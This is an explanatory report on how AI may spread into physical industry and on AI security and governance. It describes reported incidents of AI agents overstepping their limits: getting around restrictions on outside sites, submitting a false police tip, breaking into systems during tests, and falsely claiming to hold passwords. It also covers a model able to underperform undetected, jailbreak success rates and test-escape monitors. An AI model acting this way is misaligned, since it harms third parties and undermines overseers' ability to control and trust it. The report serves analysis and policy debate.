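Homes are harder still, because each one is different and people keep moving things. 1X's NEO robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot and found that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled its every movement, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks alone. For anything else, owners can book a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely. The robot learns from these sessions, but until it has learned enough, people will still do much of the housework remotely.

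### Why robots spread more slowly than software

Once developers have trained a model, they can run millions of copies on existing computers, but someone has to build, charge, and repair each robot. The battery in 1X's humanoid robot NEO lasts only about four hours. Someone also has to make sure each robot doesn't hurt anyone. A user can restart a chatbot that crashes, but a two-legged robot that loses its balance can fall on a person.

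Durability matters more than the purchase price might suggest. A simple formula for the cost of replacing one hour of human work is

c = s · (P/H + m)

A robot costs s(P/H + m) for each hour of human work it replaces, where P is its price, H is how many hours it works before wearing out, m is the hourly cost of power and repairs, and s is the time it takes to do a task divided by the time a person takes. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, needs $3 an hour for power and repairs, and takes 2.5 times as long as a person. If it lasts 20,000 hours, it costs 2.5 × ($5 + $3) = $20 for each hour of human work it replaces. If it lasts only 1,000 hours, it costs about $258, which no ordinary employer would pay.

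Lee also thinks simpler machines will often be a better choice than humanoids. If a cheap fixed robot can do 90% of a task, a factory can pay someone to set the parts beside it. People and robots would then keep working together for a long time.

Companies' own plans suggest that robots will spread gradually. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) describes one of the larger plans, under which Schaeffler, a German parts supplier, would have 1,000 to 2,000 humanoids by 2032. Samsung is more ambitious and wants to automate its factories almost fully by 2030.

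### The industrial explosion

Robots could spread much faster once they can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion and expect it to happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which doesn't require better robots. People might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them as they work, and AI could also plan production for the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as office workers lose their jobs and switch to manual work. Together these changes would multiply physical output by 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10.

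In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The factories, mines and power plants must together be able to make more of everything they need, but no single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Small machines could multiply faster than large ones, as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

To estimate how fast the second stage would go at first, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value that American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. From this ratio, they estimate that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, or perhaps one if AI managed them better. They also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night could do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five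 months. Including the cost of new factories raises this estimate to about a year, though elsewhere they describe the initial doubling time as "a few years".

Robots should also become cheaper to make as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The table shows what this would mean for 30 doublings, which would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 trillion. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power that many robots.

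| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | Time for all 30, if the first takes a year | Doubling time by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 6 years | About 9 hours |
| 5 | About 10 years | About 6 days |
| Growth never speeds up | 30 years | 1 year |

AI software improves only if someone finds a better method, but robot factories that build more robot factories would keep multiplying even if the technology never changed. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software.

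These estimates face serious objections. The tenfold gain in the first stage assumes that workers accept constant monitoring and that many office workers take manual jobs. The later doublings require every essential input to grow as fast as the robots do. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of equipment could hold back everything else if its cost fell slowly.

They are less worried about raw materials, because shortages have never stopped economic growth. But past economies grew by a few per cent a year, which left decades to find substitutes, and an economy that doubled every year would have only months. Energy could also limit growth, because a solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy needed to make another. Without better panels, factories running on solar power could not double much faster than once a year.

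An initial doubling time of one to a few years seems plausible if robots can do every task. The doubling times of hours or days are much more speculative, since they assume that costs keep falling through a billionfold increase in production. Some people think growth would be faster than even these estimates, because a superintelligence might invent nanotechnology without needing large robots first.

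### Could AI sustain itself without people?

Ajeya Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself running and expand if every human died. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance that it will be possible within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

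Cotra thinks the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better models could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Even after someone builds a robot with all the necessary physical abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

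In a Wall Street Journal test, a human operator controlled the robot NEO using a headset and controls. NEO still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, SMARTmania reports. This suggests that NEO would have needed more than better AI to do these tasks quickly, although the operator's equipment may have caused some of the delay.

Lee also argues that AI would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. An AI that had read every textbook would have the same problem.

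Cotra replies that chip factories can't keep up with demand, so companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what those workers do. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the missing knowledge by experimenting, even if it did the job badly at first. The financial argument is convincing for chip factories but weaker for the many small suppliers they depend on, where automation would earn less. Experimenting could work for those suppliers too, but each failed experiment would use up time and materials that a struggling AI population might not have.

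They also disagree about how many people AI would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and thinks that number could fall to thousands as robots take over more of the work. Lee doubts it could fall that far, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

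Cotra would push back her dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoids grew quickly, even if their hands were still poor. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If those are yearly figures and the same growth continued, the total shipped would pass 100 million in 2036, about when Cotra expects AI to be able to do without people.

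## Security and government

AI can do harm at every stage, but the typical harm changes as systems become more general and autonomous. A narrow system does harm mostly by making mistakes at its task. People can misuse a general-purpose model for crime, and an agent can do damage that nobody asked for. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, people could lose much of their influence over the economy and government. Some of these harms can be remedied after they appear, but others need to be prevented.

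### How the typical harm changes

American health systems have used narrow AI software to choose which patients should get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program, which predicted how much each patient would cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The error affected many people, but only in one kind of decision, and researchers could find it by comparing the scores with medical records.

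General-purpose models made misuse a bigger problem, because a model that can repair a program can often help someone break into one. In September 2025, Chinese state-backed spies used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 companies and government bodies and got into a few, according to Lebanon24 (2025). Copies of Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, and later searched for passwords and data. The attackers presented each job as routine technical work, so no copy had the whole plan.

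Criminals were also using Claude. Mediafax's *Inteligenţa artificială devine o unealtă majoră pentru infracţiuni, avertizează Anthropic* describes a group that used it to take data from at least 17 organisations in one month, including medical institutions and emergency services. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now carry out attacks that used to require a team.

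Agents can cause harm that nobody intends. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on the websites of outside organisations, including US government agencies. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary), these actions included running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms it shouldn't have, and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

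A small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention filling in forms. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took 72 days to discover it and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

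Some earlier incidents were worse. During cybersecurity tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models. Anthropic found two recurring problems in the Claude incidents. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

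An agent's mistakes are harder to prepare for than those of the hospital software. The hospital software could only give a patient the wrong score, but an agent with a browser can make a mistake with anything it can click on.

### Why weak links can bring harm early

Jones expects weak links to delay AI's benefits but perhaps speed up its harms. At a bank, for example, thousands of things have to work before a payment goes through. An AI that can do most of them still can't run the bank, while an attacker may only need to break one of them.

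AI's chance of being able to run a whole process could differ greatly from its chance of being able to disrupt one. Suppose a process has ten links, and AI has an independent chance p of being good enough to handle, or to break, each one. The chance that it can run the whole process is p¹⁰, and the chance that it can break at least one link is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Chance for any one link | AI can run the whole process | AI can break at least one link |
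|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost certain |

This exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because organisations keep backups and one failure seldom stops everything. An attack also has several steps, any of which can fail. In the 2025 spying campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords it didn't have, so a person had to check its results.

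Attackers can tolerate far more failures than businesses can. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 3% of the time. No bank could use a payment system that unreliable, but an attacker who tries 30 organisations has a 61% chance of getting into at least one.

Attackers also avoid much of the delay that slows ordinary adoption, since they don't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust. AI can help defenders find a flaw first, but they may then have to wait for thousands of organisations to install the repair. The most dangerous time is probably after attackers gain a new capability and before most of the repairs are in place.

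Jones also asks how much society should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI that people cannot control. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5% of national output every year. Jones admits that this calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, but he considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American output, easy to justify. Companies racing each other won't spend enough on their own because much of the risk falls on other people, so he suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety.

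### OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra

Cybersecurity is a good test of Jones's argument because AI has advanced quickly there and the attacks need no factory or laboratory. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, sets two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model that meets either one qualifies:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them.
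- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only that February.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for writing working attacks on known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it combined flaws in a well-protected browser into an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a file.

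Jones's argument predicts this pattern. The same model passed under 10% of the untidy office tasks in GDPx, so it could break into well-protected systems long before it could do most of an office's work. However, the rating describes what Astra can do with special access, and the version most customers use has safeguards.

When people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses automatic filters and watches risky accounts more closely. It gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow. This seems sensible, since it gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have the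 same tool. However, the safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

### How rules depend on capability

OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model rated Critical but doesn't prohibit its release. The company encrypted saved versions of Astra, monitored its use of tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before internal use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days after announcing the rating. The company set the threshold, ran the evaluation, and judged its own safeguards sufficient, so outsiders have to trust it on much of this.

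The European Union's AI Act regulates uses and models separately. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. These duties depend on what the system is for, regardless of how capable it is, which suits narrow AI well. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

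Rules based on use don't suit a general-purpose model, since its developer can't know everything people will do with it. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

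A fixed computing threshold becomes a worse guide to capability every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching the abilities of a model that needed 10²⁵ calculations would take only a ninth as many two years later, and the new model would fall below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, but only after someone notices the problem.

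Uneven abilities also make AI harder to regulate. A rule that applied only to AGI, or only to models above some average score, could have missed Astra, whose cybersecurity skills are far ahead of its office work. Separate thresholds for each danger are better, but they can still miss a model that cannot do one necessary step if a person can do it instead. In the 2025 spying campaign, a human operator reviewed the agents' findings for two to ten minutes before approving the next steps, so a test of the model alone would have underestimated what the operator and the agents could do together.

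The software around a model can also change its test score a great deal, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, so a dangerous model could stay below a safety threshold because its evaluators used a poor setup. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do this, it could do so without detection. That doesn't mean Astra would underperform unprompted, but it weakens any rule that treats a low score as proof of safety.

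The false police tip came from a small model with permission to use web forms, so a threshold for dangerous capabilities would not have stopped it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that identical standards for different agents can create needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. Rules for agents should therefore depend on what an agent can access as well as how capable its model is.

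### RAND's five national security problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could match a million of the best programmers. Mitre, who works at RAND, described five problems that AGI could raise:

1. A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that completely disables a rival's ability to strike back in the same way.
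2. AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for example by making forces easier to find or giving large numbers an advantage over precision.
3. It might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act as an independent force in the world, beyond human control.
5. The race to build it might cause a conflict, even if nobody succeeds.

Jones's reasoning makes the wonder weapon look less likely. A criminal needs only one target's defences to fail, but a country planning a perfect first strike must disable all of its rival's means of retaliation. If the rival has 20 independent means and the attack has a 95% chance of disabling each, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives. The attack would be more likely to disable them all if they relied on the same software.

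Mitre argues that being first to develop AGI may matter less than feared, because the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well is more important than inventing it. If armed forces take years to reorganise around AGI, a lead of six or seven months may make little difference.

He also accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. Building a biological weapon still takes materials and laboratory skill, though AI agents may help with some of the steps. This argument doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where writing the program is most of the work.

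The last problem is the hardest to dismiss because it depends on what governments believe, whether or not AGI is close. A government that thinks its rival is months from a decisive weapon may attack first even if the weapon is impossible.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a war, an attack or any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many separate decisions that each make sense to the person making them.

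"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from two reasons why economies and governments roughly serve people today. People deliberately control these systems, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems need people to work in them. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn the money to buy it. Consumer spending is about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

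If AI replaces human work, strikes achieve little, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to faster rivals that don't. The winners can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for a government to reverse the process.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, much like the workers in Restrepo's model. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent either outcome, because both come from competition between the owners.

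*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that such an outcome is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that people might be right to hand over many decisions, since AI that shares their aims could be less selfish and more competent than they are, and that people may be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

The second reply holds as long as people can take the decisions back, but whether they could is disputed. *Also very rough response*, a comment defending the paper, gives the example of the British king, who has little real power although the government does many things in his name. People might similarly keep the right to overrule AI but lose the practical ability to do so.

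Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. The feedback loops it describes all make matters worse, but conflicts and organised movements in real societies can slow a technology or change its direction. He expects some of the largest disruptions to come from people reacting to advanced AI before it arrives, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

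History supports Jedlička on this point, because people rarely give up their income without protest. But most successful movements could withhold something, such as labour, taxes or a willingness to fight. If AI can supply all three, resistance will probably work best early, while employers and governments still need people.

### Whether to act on capability or on effects

Governments can act when AI passes a set level of capability, or they can wait until its effects appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends the first approach for safety and security and the second for policy on jobs. It gives two example signs that AI is advancing faster than planners assumed: agents that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

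The first sign may be close, because the longest time horizon will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months if METR's trend continues. But agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks, so a government that wants to use such a trigger has to choose the test and the success rate beforehand. Otherwise, people will argue about whether AI has met it.

Waiting for effects to appear before acting works when the warning comes early enough for a response and people can repair the damage. The main harms differ greatly in how early the warning comes and how far people can repair the damage.

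| Harm | Likely warning | Can people repair it? | Better basis for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a narrow system | Audits can reveal it | Usually, for future cases | Effects |
| Job losses | Months or years of data | Partly, with money and new work | Effects |
| Unintended actions by agents | Many small incidents | Usually, so far | Both |
| A major cyberattack | Perhaps hours | Partly | Capability |
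| A disease that someone designs with AI | Perhaps none | Not the deaths | Capability |
| Gradual loss of influence | Years, but hard to interpret | Perhaps not | Effects, with triggers chosen early |

Safeguards triggered by what an AI system can do will sometimes respond to false alarms and get in the way of useful work. They are usually still worthwhile when the risk is a cyberattack or an epidemic, but often not when the risk is job loss, because the same capability can lead to very different results for workers, as the UK scenarios illustrate. A government that bans a tool because it could replace accountants might prevent a change that would have kept them all employed.

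Companies already use both approaches with agents. OpenAI responded to an effect when it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It also delayed parts of Astra's development because of what the model might be able to do. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, but neither company is stopping. The separate delay that Anthropic announced in November was a precaution, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

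Small incidents are useful warnings only if someone reports them. In September, American technology leaders signed an agreement to police themselves, and President Trump called it "morally binding". After Anthropic's October report, his administration required AI companies to notify affected parties. A company still has to notice an incident before it can report it, and in Philadelphia that took more than two months.

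People may not have enough time to respond even to a gradual loss of influence. Each year's change may look harmless, and the people who would have to act may have less power by the time the trend is clear. A government could commit itself early, for example by passing a law that pays everyone a share of AI profits if labour's share of national income falls below 45%. There is little sign of such planning in the United States. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 items of federal AI governance and found that 94.7% did not cover inequality or declining job quality at all.
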